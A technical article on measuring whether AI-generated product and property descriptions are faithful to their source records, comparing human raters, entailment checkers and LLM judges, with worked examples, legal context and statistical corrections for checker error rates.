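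The researchers tried the test on several kinds of text, including single sentences that describe a table. Five trained annotators judged whether the table supported each sentence. Any two of them agreed 92% of the time, and alpha was 0.74. By the end of the study, an annotator needed about 194 seconds per sentence, so collecting all five judgments on one sentence took about 16 minutes of annotator time. The table supported 85% to 89% of the models' sentences and 91% of those written by people.

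Judging the whole text can catch errors that separate checks miss. Suppose a shop sells a backpack in two versions, navy nylon and black canvas, and the generated copy describes a "navy canvas backpack". A rater who checks each word separately might accept both because they appear in the product record, but one who reads the phrase as a whole should notice that the shop doesn't sell this combination.

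But if the whole text gets one strict verdict, a literal rater would reject any marketing description with a little praise in it, because a statement like "According to the record, the backpack is effortlessly stylish" is false. Evaluators who use this test on marketing copy need to decide beforehand which phrases it applies to.

### Whether smaller judgements are more reliable

The most direct comparison of claim-by-claim checking with overall scores comes from research on summaries. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested two ways of rating the faithfulness of 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. In one, three people gave each summary an overall score. In the other, the researchers split the sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, and three people labelled each clause as faithful or not. The summary's score was the share of faithful clauses.

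The table shows how far the raters' scores for a summary typically differed, as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale.

| Summaries | One overall score | Clause labels |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, with copying restricted | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Both methods ranked the systems in the same order. Overall scores might therefore be enough for a developer who only wants to know which system is more faithful, though the clause labels gave more precise estimates.

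Some of the improvement occurs because careless mistakes partly cancel out across thirty yes-or-no labels, so a score based on them varies less than one based on a single impression. The raters may also have differed in skill. The improvement was largest for the stories, where Krishna and colleagues took the overall scores from an earlier study and hired other people to label the clauses. The smaller spread doesn't prove that clause labels are more accurate, because raters who agree can all miss the same error.

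Labelling only part of each text saves money. When Krishna and colleagues ranked summaries using a random half of the clauses, the ranking correlated at 0.89 with the one based on all the clauses. This is good enough for comparing texts but risky for approving copy before publication. If a description has ten claims and one is invented, a rater who checks five at random will miss the invention half the time.

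### What counts as a claim in marketing

Raters can label claims consistently only if they agree on what a claim is. News summaries consist mostly of checkable statements, while marketing copy mixes them with praise, hints and rounded numbers.

| Wording | Type | What the rater should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Waterproof" | Factual claim | Look for evidence of water protection in the source |
| "High-quality materials" | Usually puffery | Leave it out of the score unless the context makes it specific |
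| "Perfect for commuting" | Puffery with an implied claim | Write down what a buyer would infer, then check that |
| "Nearly 2,000 sq ft" for a home of 1,828 sq ft | Rounding | Compare the difference with a limit set beforehand |

A watch-case pitch in El and Zou's experiment included the phrase "high-quality materials." Buyers learn almost nothing from the phrase, and no ordinary test could prove it wrong. But "high-quality materials that last ten years" is a factual claim about durability, even though it begins with praise.

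It can be hard to tell a subjective phrase from a factual claim. Kasner and colleagues also had language models mark errors. They considered "long-lasting usage" subjective, so they judged the models mistaken when they flagged it as a factual error. But in a phone description, many buyers would read the phrase as a claim about battery life, which can be measured. A rater whose record lists battery capacity but no running time could reasonably call it unsupported.

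"Perfect for commuting" suggests that a bag suits a trip to work, which raters can check even though nobody could show that a bag is "perfect". The backpack record gives some support for this, since the bag is light and has a laptop sleeve. If the copy said "perfect for rainy commutes", buyers would infer that the bag keeps water out, and the record doesn't support that. When raters write down the implied claim before they look for evidence, two who disagree can see whether they read the phrase differently.

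The wording about the home's size comes from a human-written listing that *AI Realtor* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives as an example of vague language. 2,000 square feet is 9% too high, although "nearly" means that the home is smaller than that. "About 1,800" would be within 2% of the actual size. A 5% limit on rounding would allow "about 1,800" and reject "nearly 2,000". For the number of bedrooms, it would be sensible to allow no rounding at all. The limit also needs to suit the product, because a shelf might not fit if its stated width is wrong by 5%. Without such limits, raters have to invent their own. The models that Kasner and colleagues tested sometimes marked rounded values as misleading, and the researchers suggest that more detailed guidelines would prevent this.

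### Advertising law and unsupported claims

Advertising law draws a similar line between factual claims and praise, but it doesn't judge claims against the generator's source. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal rules against deceptive advertising. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, an ad is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something likely to affect their decisions. Implied claims and misleading omissions can also make an ad deceptive. The FTC generally doesn't pursue exaggeration that ordinary consumers wouldn't take seriously.

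The FTC's 1984 statement on substantiation adds that advertisers need a reasonable basis for objective claims before publishing them. How much evidence they need depends on factors such as the type of claim, the product and the harm if the claim is false. If an advertisement mentions a particular kind of proof, such as "laboratory tested", the advertiser must have at least that proof.

The European Union's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices works in much the same way. It prohibits false information, and accurate information presented in a way likely to deceive the average consumer, if it is likely to lead to a purchase or other decision that the consumer would not otherwise have made. Courts and regulators can require a trader to provide evidence for a factual claim and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is insufficient. The directive allows exaggerated statements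 that nobody is meant to take literally, but a 2024 amendment limits this for environmental claims by banning general ones such as "eco-friendly" unless the trader can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance.

Legality therefore depends on truth, evidence and the likely effect on buyers. An unfaithful claim can be lawful, and a faithful one can break the rules:

| Situation | Faithful to the record? | Likely legal position |
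|---|---|---|
| The copy says "waterproof". The record doesn't mention water, but the seller has test results that prove the claim. | No | Lawful |
| The copy says "waterproof". The bag is waterproof, but the seller has no evidence. | No | At risk, because the seller can't substantiate the claim |
| The copy and the record both say 22 litres, but the bag holds 17. | Yes | Misleading if the difference would affect buyers' decisions |

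A faithfulness check still helps a seller who wants to obey these rules. It lists the claims that the record doesn't support, so the seller can look for other evidence or delete them. But the seller also has to make sure that the record itself is right.

### AI Realtor and the test with home buyers

Attribute checks are common in studies of property listings, where the source is a long list of fields. Wu and colleagues used one to test whether their AI Realtor system could persuade home buyers without misstating the facts.

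The system starts with a small neural network trained on listings from the property site Zillow. The network uses a home's attributes to predict which selling features a realtor would mention, such as natural light or good transport. The system then prioritises features that the buyer cares about and points out those that are rare among similar homes. GPT-4o writes the description from the attributes and the chosen features.

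About 100 residents of Illinois who knew the Chicago housing market took part in the test. Each first answered questions about what they wanted in a home, then compared ten pairs of descriptions drawn from about 1,000 Chicago listings. For each pair, they saw the home's photographs and basic facts, and chose the description they preferred without knowing who or what had written it. Wu and colleagues screened the participants and included pairs of nearly identical texts to check that they were paying attention.

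The researchers turned the choices into ratings using Elo, a scoring system from chess. Every writer starts at 1,000 points, gains points for winning a comparison and loses points for losing. A win over a higher-rated opponent earns more points.

| Writer | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Realtors | 947 |
| GPT-4o, given all the attributes | 1052 |
| AI Realtor with only the predicted features | 1151 |
| Full AI Realtor | 1318 |

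A writer with a rating of e₁ should beat one with a rating of e₀ with a probability of

1 / (1 + 10^((e₀ − e₁)/400))

Elo ratings of 1318 and 947 give the higher-rated writer an expected win rate of 89%. Wu and colleagues report that AI Realtor won 70% of its comparisons with realtors. The 70% figure describes this contest better, because Elo ratings also depend on results against the other writers.

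The full system had an advantage because it used each buyer's preferences, while the realtors had written for everyone. The version with only the predicted features didn't use those preferences, but its rating was still 204 points above the realtors', a little over half of the full system's lead.

Better prose could also explain the result, since some realtors write badly. One participant said that a description in capital letters felt like "getting yelled at". To test this, Wu and colleagues ran another experiment in which GPT-4o polished the realtors' descriptions. AI Realtor won 254 of 336 comparisons with the polished texts, lost 51 and tied 31. Polishing alone doesn't explain its success, although the polished texts still weren't tailored to the buyer.

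### How AI Realtor's facts were checked

Wu and colleagues required exact figures for price, living area, bedrooms and bathrooms. The address and Zillow's "home insights", a list of highlights such as hardwood floors or a private balcony, only had to be roughly right. The two faithfulness scores are

F_exact = exact attributes described correctly ÷ exact attributes mentioned

F_approx = sum of (score ÷ 10) for each approximate attribute mentioned ÷ approximate attributes mentioned

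where each approximate attribute receives a score from 0 to 10. If a listing gives the right price and number of bedrooms but the wrong living area, and doesn't mention bathrooms, F_exact is 2/3. Leaving out the bathrooms costs nothing.

For the exact attributes, GPT-4o extracted the values from the description, and software compared them with the record. For the approximate ones, GPT-4o extracted the address and highlights and scored how well they matched. Three graduate students repeated the checks by hand. Their agreement with one another (kappa) was 0.74 for exact attributes and 0.58 for approximate ones.

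GPT-4o and the students ranked the writers in nearly the same order on exact attributes, but their rankings differed on approximate ones, probably in part because the standard was looser. For example, GPT-4o was instructed to count an address as a good match if the description gave only the city and state, while a person might reasonably expect a street. Both rated AI Realtor as more faithful than the realtors on exact attributes and about as faithful on approximate ones.

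Part of AI Realtor's lead on exact attributes may come from style. Wu and colleagues attribute the realtors' lower scores to vague wording, citing the listing with "nearly 2,000" square feet. That listing also gives the exact figure, 1,828, in brackets. GPT-4o had to extract a single value for the living area, so if it chose 2,000, the listing would fail even though the buyer could read the correct number. A rule for rounding would separate such cases from false information.

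### What an attribute check leaves out

Both formulas divide by the number of attributes that the description mentions, so a claim about anything else doesn't affect the score. If a generator invents a heated garage, F_exact stays the same because garages aren't among the four exact attributes.

The approximate check could catch an invented lake view, because GPT-4o extracts views along with the other highlights. But its instructions describe a good match as one where the description correctly identifies a significant subset of the true highlights, and they don't mention a penalty for extra ones. GPT-4o might lower the score anyway.

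In one example from the paper, plain GPT-4o advertised a house in Chicago's Fuller Park with a "rare, close-to-an-Olympic-sized swimming pool bonus". Another description of the same house places the Olympic-sized pool in a nearby park. A buyer could easily think the house has its own pool. Checking only the price, living area, bedrooms and bathrooms could miss this error, since those details could all be correct.

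This gap matters for AI Realtor because it adds selling features based on predictions. The network's predictions matched the realtors' descriptions about 69% of the time. Some mismatches are harmless, since a realtor may leave out a feature that the home has. Others could lead the system to prompt GPT-4o to highlight a feature that the home lacks. AI Realtor was therefore found to be at least as faithful as realtors only on the checked attributes, and its rate of invented features could be higher or lower than the realtors' rate.

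Thomson and Reiter found a similar weakness in an automatic measure that compares basketball reports with the game statistics. The statistics listed points by quarter but not by half, and the measure failed to detect an invented half-time score.

An evaluator can close the gap by starting from the text instead of the record:

F_all = supported claims in the text ÷ all factual claims in the text

This is the faithfulness fraction used earlier for the backpack descriptions, with puffery left out. Suppose that an invented property record contains these details:

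- price: $425,000
- living area: 1,828 square feet
- bedrooms: 3
- bathrooms: 2
- address: Chicago
- home insights: hardwood floors, private balcony

A generator produces this listing, also invented:

> This charming Chicago home offers three bedrooms, two bathrooms and 1,828 square feet for $425,000. Enjoy hardwood floors, a private balcony, a lake view, a renovated kitchen and a garage.

The listing makes ten factual claims, and the record supports all but the lake view, the renovated kitchen and the garage. "Charming" is puffery. If the approximate check gives full marks for the address and the highlights, the scores are:

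| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| F_exact | 4 ÷ 4 | 1.00 |
| F_approx | (10/10 + 10/10) ÷ 2 | 1.00 |
| F_all | 7 ÷ 10 | 0.70 |

F_all depends on how raters treat praise. Suppose the generator adds five more phrases like "charming". The score would rise to 12/15, or 0.80, if raters counted these as supported claims, and fall to 7/15, or 0.47, if they counted them as unsupported. Leaving puffery out of the count keeps the score at 0.70.

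The score also depends on how raters split the text into claims. If the listing had "a heated two-car garage", one rater might count a single unsupported claim and another might count three: the garage, its heating and its size. The first rater's score would be 7/10, or 0.70, and the second's would be 7/12, or 0.58. A practical rule is to treat each detail a buyer could check independently as its own claim.

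A generator can also improve its score by adding accurate claims without removing any invented ones. Adding five accurate claims would raise this listing's F_all to 0.80, but the buyer would still find no lake view, renovated kitchen or garage. Evaluators should therefore report the number of unsupported claims per listing along with the share.

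## Automatic checkers and how they compare with human raters

Few sellers can pay people to check every claim in thousands of product descriptions, so many use software. An entailment checker is a fairly small model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to rate whether the copy is faithful to its source. Both are much cheaper than human raters, but their results are hard to interpret unless the evaluator knows which mistakes they make and how often.

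### How an entailment checker works

An entailment checker compares a source with a piece of copy. It learns from pairs of texts that people have labelled as entailment (the second text follows from the first), contradiction or neutral. For marketing copy, these labels correspond to supported, contradicted and unsupported claims. The checker should label "The backpack is waterproof" as neutral if the source doesn't indicate whether it is.

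Many checkers return a score from 0 to 1 instead of a label, and the evaluator chooses a threshold. Vectara counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. A higher threshold catches more unsupported claims but also rejects more faithful copy.

Some checkers can't read a long source all at once. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, tested an early version of Vectara's checker at the travel company Expedia. It could read only 512 tokens at a time, so they split each source into overlapping segments, compared the copy with every segment and kept the highest score. This works only if one segment contains all the evidence. If a sentence mentions both the nylon and the warranty, and the landing page describes them far apart, no segment supports the whole sentence. Splitting the copy into single claims first avoids the problem.

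Entailment also has a loose meaning in the training data, where a very probable inference is enough. A checker trained on this data might accept the claim that a nylon backpack dries quickly, although the product record doesn't mention drying.

### How an LLM judge works

An LLM judge receives the source, the copy and a set of instructions. Jing and colleagues' prompt asks the judge to check facts and adjectives, look for speculation, explain its reasoning and give a score from 1 to 5:

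| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | The source supports everything |
| 4 | One minor item lacks support |
| 3 | Several items lack support, but none would bother a reader |
| 2 | At least one item is wrong and unsupported, and would bother a reader |
| 1 | Most or all of the text is wrong or unsupported |

A backpack description whose only unsupported claim is "waterproof" could get a 4 or a 2, depending on how much the judge thinks buyers would mind. Only a 5 means that the copy has no unsupported claims, so an evaluator who wants none has to set the threshold at 5.

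Other judges split the copy into claims and label each one. The judge in *HalluScan* (2026) reports the share of supported claims, the same faithfulness fraction used earlier for the backpack descriptions. Its prompt tells it to consider general knowledge as well as the source. That instruction should be removed for product copy, because it lets the judge accept claims that the source doesn't support.

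### Expedia's test on travel texts

Jing and colleagues compared the two kinds of checker on four sets of Expedia texts. Two sets contained summaries of customer-service chats, and a third contained very short summaries of reviews. The fourth, which was closest to marketing, contained headlines and descriptions of holiday properties that Claude 3 Haiku wrote from structured data.

The researchers had few unfaithful examples, so they made their own. They treated 324 texts as faithful and had GPT-4o rewrite each of the 1,393 sentences in those texts in two ways. One version changed a fact, such as turning a one-bedroom holiday home near One World Trade Center into a three-bedroom apartment miles away. The other kept the sentence and added a detail, such as a short walk to Trinity Church.

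A perfect checker would give every original a 5 and every altered sentence a 1. The table shows how far the scores were from those targets on average, after the researchers converted the entailment scores to the same scale.

| Checker | Original texts | Original sentences | Fact changed | Fact added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.15 | 0.37 | 2.24 | 3.14 |
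| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.01 | 3.48 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Vectara's entailment checker | 0.53 | 0.57 | 1.02 | 2.24 |
| The same checker, trained on added facts | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

These models are now old, but the table shows why a test needs faithful examples as well as errors. Llama looks nearly perfect on the altered sentences because it gave low scores to almost everything, while Haiku gave high scores to almost everything.

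Four of the five checkers handled additions worse than changes; the exception was trained on added facts. Part of GPT-4's gap comes from the test itself, because the prompt allows a score of 4 for one minor unsupported item, but the researchers expected a 1. The entailment checker had no such instruction, yet its error was still more than twice as high for additions as for changes.

Training on synthetic additions gave the entailment checker a lower average error than GPT-4 (0.56 against 0.66). The checker may partly have learned GPT-4o's style of adding facts, though, and some of the additions were easy to spot, such as a sentence comparing the price of a booking to that of a new iPhone.

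In a second experiment, the researchers took 51 five-sentence summaries and replaced the sentences one by one with altered versions. With one changed fact, GPT-4's average score fell from 4.90 to 3.23. With one added fact, it fell only to 4.13. At that average, more than half of the summaries must have scored 4 or 5, and would have met a pass mark of 4. Asking for an explanation made GPT-4 stricter. When all five sentences contained an added fact, it gave an average of 1.29 with explanations and 2.16 without.

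The property descriptions were hard for every checker. The judges' instructions were to reject adjectives with no basis in the source, but Expedia had allowed the generator to use expressive ones. Judges need the same rule about puffery as human raters, or they will report permitted praise as errors.

### A two-phase detector for product listings

*Hallucination Detection in LLM-enriched Product Listings* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a cheaper process, designed for Amazon, for checking product listings that a language model had partly filled in or rewritten. The first phase searches the original listing for the words of each new value, or similar ones, and flags values without a match. It is designed for high recall, meaning it should find most real errors even if it raises many false alarms. Claude 2 then checks only the flagged values to improve precision, the share of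 flags that are correct.

In one example, the model added a brand and a size to a listing. The first phase found the brand in the product's name and accepted it. The size had no match, and Claude 2 confirmed that it was unsupported.

The researchers tested the detector on 2,765 short attribute values, such as colours, and 12,126 passages of free text. They report precision, recall and F1 (which combines the two) as multiples of company targets that they don't disclose, so 1.00 means that the detector met the target. These are the results when the first phase looked for exact word matches:

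| Measure | Short values | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged in the first phase | 7.4% | 12.5% |
| Precision before Claude 2 | 1.05 | 0.23 |
| Recall before Claude 2 | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| F1 before Claude 2 | 1.07 | 0.36 |
| F1 after Claude 2, best prompt | 1.09 | 0.37 |

The precision target can't be above 100%, so precision on free text was at most 23%, meaning that at least three quarters of the flags were false alarms. Claude 2 removed too few of them to make much difference. The detector worked on the parts of a listing that resemble a product record, but not on the parts where most marketing language appears.

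The researchers attribute the detector's "false alarms" to ambiguous wording and common sense. For one sandal, the model gave "Walking" as the recommended use. Annotators accepted this as obvious, but the detector flagged it because the listing didn't mention walking. The detector was right under a strict definition of support, so some of the "false alarms" come from the annotators' looser rule.

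A newer judge would probably do better than Claude 2 in the second phase, but it could only review what the first phase flagged. If a listing mentions a "waterproof cover, sold separately", word matching could accept a claim that the bag itself is waterproof, and that claim would never reach the judge.

### Checking a model against its own predictions

*A Multimodal, Multitask System for Generating E Commerce Text Listings from Images* compares the generated text with the system's own predicted attributes, which requires no human labels. Putting those predictions in the prompt lowered the "hallucination rate", but it would make the text match the predictions whether or not they were right.

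The rate doesn't count additions outside the predicted attributes. In one example, the system's copy mentions a zip on a hooded sweatshirt that doesn't have one. None of the attributes covers how a garment fastens, so the zip can't raise the rate.

One of the paper's experiments shows that the measure can mislead. When the system was not trained to predict attributes, the "hallucination rate" rose to 67%. The paper concludes that learning to predict attributes keeps the text factual. But the untrained predictions were almost all wrong, with an F1 of 0.017, so even an accurate description would usually have contradicted them.

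### What happens when errors are rare

A checker with moderate error rates can give a badly wrong estimate of how much copy is unfaithful. In *R2D2*, Nan, Flores and colleagues (2022) measured these error rates for an entailment model on sentences that answer questions about tables. They created unfaithful versions by replacing a name, date or similar item with a wrong one. The model accepted 86.17% of the original sentences, wrongly rejecting about 14%, and it also accepted 36.20% of the altered ones.

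Here is what those rates would do to 1,000 sentences if 5% were unfaithful:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| Faithful | 131 | 819 | 950 |
| Total | 163 | 837 | 1,000 |

The checker would report that 16.3% of the sentences are unfaithful, more than three times the true rate, and only one flag in five would be correct. If the developer then halved the true rate to 2.5%, the reported rate would fall only to 15.1%, so a large improvement would barely show in the results.

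An evaluator who knows the checker's error rates can correct for them. Let θ be the true share of unfaithful sentences, d the share of unfaithful sentences that the checker detects, and f the share of faithful ones that it wrongly flags. The share it flags overall is

p = dθ + f(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (d − f)

In the example, this is (0.163 − 0.138) / (0.638 − 0.138), or 0.05. The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it with a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in d and f.

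That uncertainty can be large. If the evaluator estimates f from 200 faithful sentences, the estimate could easily be off by five percentage points, which would shift the corrected rate by about nine. Labelling 200 random sentences and ignoring the checker would give a margin of error of only about three points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when d and f are close, because the formula divides by their difference.

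Having very few labelled errors causes a similar problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether recommended products were in a shop's or film site's catalogue. For the film site, raters found only three items outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

False alarms matter even more when the generator rarely invents anything. For *Towards Faithful Industrial RAG*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent had experts check answers to advertisers' questions. The experts found invented information in 0.13% of the best system's answers. An automatic checker that caught every invention but wrongly flagged 1% of faithful answers would put the rate at about 1.1%, more than eight times the true rate.

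### How well current judges agree with people

An LLM judge can agree with human raters most of the time and still miss most of the unsupported claims they find. *EJAI* (2026), which describes a system that answers questions about data centres and the environment, compared the labels that pairs of researchers gave 185 claims with those of two LLM judges. Its counts also show how often each judge flagged a claim that a rater had flagged, assuming every label was either "supported" or "unsupported".

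| Compared with a rater's labels | Agreement | Claims called unsupported | Raters' 35 "unsupported" labels matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other rater | 88.6% | 9.5% | 14 |
| GPT-4o | 90.0% | 3.8% | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.1% | 13.5% | 15 |
| A judge that accepts everything | 90.5% | 0% | 0 |

GPT-4o agreed with the raters slightly more often than a second rater did, but a judge that accepted every claim would have agreed even more often. GPT-6 Astra agreed less often overall because it flagged more claims, yet it matched about as many of the raters' flags as a second rater did. The second rater matched only 14 of 35 flags, so these raters often disagreed about which claims lacked support.

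*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) contains a similar case from a task unrelated to marketing. GPT-5 agreed with human annotators on 93.8% of 130 texts but rejected only one of the eight texts they had rejected, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected six of them.

The closest recent test to writing from a product record is *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026). Nine models turned short lists of facts into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian. The researchers scored 540 outputs for faithfulness from 1 to 5 and used them to refine the judge's prompt. They then scored 108 new outputs to test each judge on examples not used to write the prompt. Weighted kappa, the agreement statistic in the table, counts close scores as partial agreement.

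| Judge | Weighted kappa on new outputs | Same score as the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.755 | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning effort | 0.750 | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning effort | 0.739 | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.711 | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.350 | 48.1% |

The strongest automatic judges did well, but their scores were not nearly close enough to the researchers' to replace them. Each output had only one final human score, so it's unclear how much more closely a second person would have matched it. The scores also reflected missing facts and text in the wrong language, so they don't show how well a judge finds unsupported claims alone.

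DeepSeek's kappa fell to 0.350 from 0.555 on the 540 outputs. The researchers had refined the prompt with DeepSeek, so the drop suggests that the prompt fitted those examples too closely. An evaluator who adjusts a judge's prompt should therefore set aside some labelled copy for a final test.

The choice of judge also affected the study's main result. Kochelka and colleagues tested whether models write less faithfully when given false facts. Faithfulness fell by 0.18 points when DeepSeek was the judge, but by 0.05 when Kimi was. Kimi also gave higher scores than the researchers did, by 0.35 points when the source facts were true but only 0.16 when they were false. If judges are generally more lenient towards text that sounds true, that would be a serious weakness in checking marketing copy, where an invented feature is usually plausible. The experiment didn't test this directly, because it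 varied the truth of the source facts.

Judges don't always agree with themselves either. When the researchers ran the same prompt twice, 8.9% of Kimi's scores and 11.1% of DeepSeek's changed.

Using an entailment model for the final decision may still be worthwhile. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) made answers progressively less accurate and measured how closely the scores followed the drop in accuracy. A system that used a language model to split the text and an entailment model to label the sentences did better than an LLM judge. The comparison used small open models, so the result may not hold for the strongest judges.

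### Whether judges favour their own text

If a judge gives high scores to text from its own model, it may be biased, or the text may simply be better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to separate the two explanations. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then scored all the answers, which three trained raters had also scored. In simplified form, the researchers fitted

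judge's score = a + b × human score + c × (1 if the judge wrote the text, otherwise 0)

The value of c is the number of extra points a judge gives its own text when people consider the quality equal. The full version has a similar term for models from the same company.

Across all the qualities tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own text, and GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own companies. The effect was small, but it was about as large as the gap in scores between those two models. For faithfulness, the pattern was less consistent. Mistral Large favoured itself more than it did on other qualities, while Llama 3 8B marked its own text down. All nine models are now old, so current judges need testing.

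Evaluators can reduce the risk by using a judge from a different company. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) did this by using GPT-5.2 to check persuasive product explanations. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* (2026) instead took a majority vote among judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A vote limits the influence of one biased judge, but it can miss rare errors, as it can with human raters.

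### Vague and implied claims

There is little evidence on how well current judges handle the vague wording common in advertisements. In *Toolflation* (2026), AI agents sell software tools and rewrite the descriptions to attract buyers. Gemini 3.8 Flash reads each description and lists which of twelve types of data the tool claims to provide. When the researchers repeated this with Claude, it counted loosely worded offers that Gemini had left out. Both judges still found that the same seller model exaggerated most.

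The Gemini judge ignores blanket claims such as "complete product data", so a seller could exaggerate without being counted. The researchers checked for this separately and found most of the seller models had replaced such phrases with specific ones. They compared the two judges with each other but not with people, so the results don't show which one reads vague claims as a buyer would. Older evidence suggests that this kind of reading is difficult for an automatic judge. In the AI Realtor study, GPT-4o and human checkers ranked the writers differently on loosely defined attributes, and in El and Zou's small check, GPT-4o missed two of ten misrepresentations.

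A detailed rubric can settle some cases in advance. The rubric in *E-VAds* (2026), a test based on shopping videos, accepts words like "soft" and "breathable" if the video supports them, but rejects "best" and "#1". It also accepts common-sense claims about ordinary products, for example that a down jacket keeps you warm. These rules concern what an advertisement may lawfully say, so a judge that followed them could pass claims that the product record doesn't support.

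### Combining a checker with human raters

Raters often review only the copy that a checker has flagged. This removes false alarms but can't reveal what the checker missed, so they also need a random sample of the copy it accepted. Suppose that a checker flags 600 of 10,000 product descriptions, and raters label some from each group:

| Group | Descriptions | Labelled | Found unfaithful | Estimated total unfaithful |
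|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 360 |
| Accepted | 9,400 | 400 | 12 (3%) | 282 |
| All | 10,000 | 600 | | 642 |

The estimated rate is 6.4%, with a margin of about 1.6 percentage points. Counting only confirmed flags would have given 3.6%. The checker's figure of 6% is close to the estimate only because its 240 false alarms nearly cancel the 282 unfaithful descriptions it missed. A seller who relied on it to choose which descriptions to correct would leave almost half of the unfaithful ones uncorrected.

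The labels also provide the error rates needed to correct later results. This checker detects 56% of unfaithful descriptions (360 of 642) and wrongly flags 2.6% of faithful ones (240 of 9,358). If it flags 8% of next month's descriptions, the corrected rate is (0.08 − 0.026) / (0.56 − 0.026), or about 10%. The correction works only if the checker's error rates stay the same. A new generator may change them by making subtler additions, or by receiving more lenient scores because it comes from the same company as the checker. Raters should therefore label a new sample whenever the generator changes.

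Raters should work without seeing the checker's verdict, which could sway them. When a rater and the checker disagree, the rater isn't always right. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people reviewed cases where LLM judges disagreed with the existing labels on news summaries. They decided the summary contained a hallucination in 83% of these cases from one dataset and 73% from the other.

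A random sample can't reveal claims that both the checker and the rater miss. Errors planted in faithful descriptions, as in the tests of human raters described earlier, can help to estimate those. *MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for testing LLM judges, builds on earlier work that used planted errors in this way. The errors should cover the different ways in which copy departs from its source:

| Planted error | Example for the backpack |
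|---|---|
| Changed value | "Holds 25 litres" |
| Invented feature | "Has a hidden pocket" |
| Claim without the usual keyword | "Keeps the rain out" |
| Implied claim | "Perfect for rainy commutes" |

The test should also include faithful paraphrases, such as "24-month warranty", to measure false alarms. The evaluator should report results separately for each type, since a high score on changed values could hide a failure to notice invented features. If the checker catches 90% of the planted errors but only 56% of those in the human-labelled sample, the planted errors are too easy, and the evaluator should make them subtler before using them to estimate what everyone missed.
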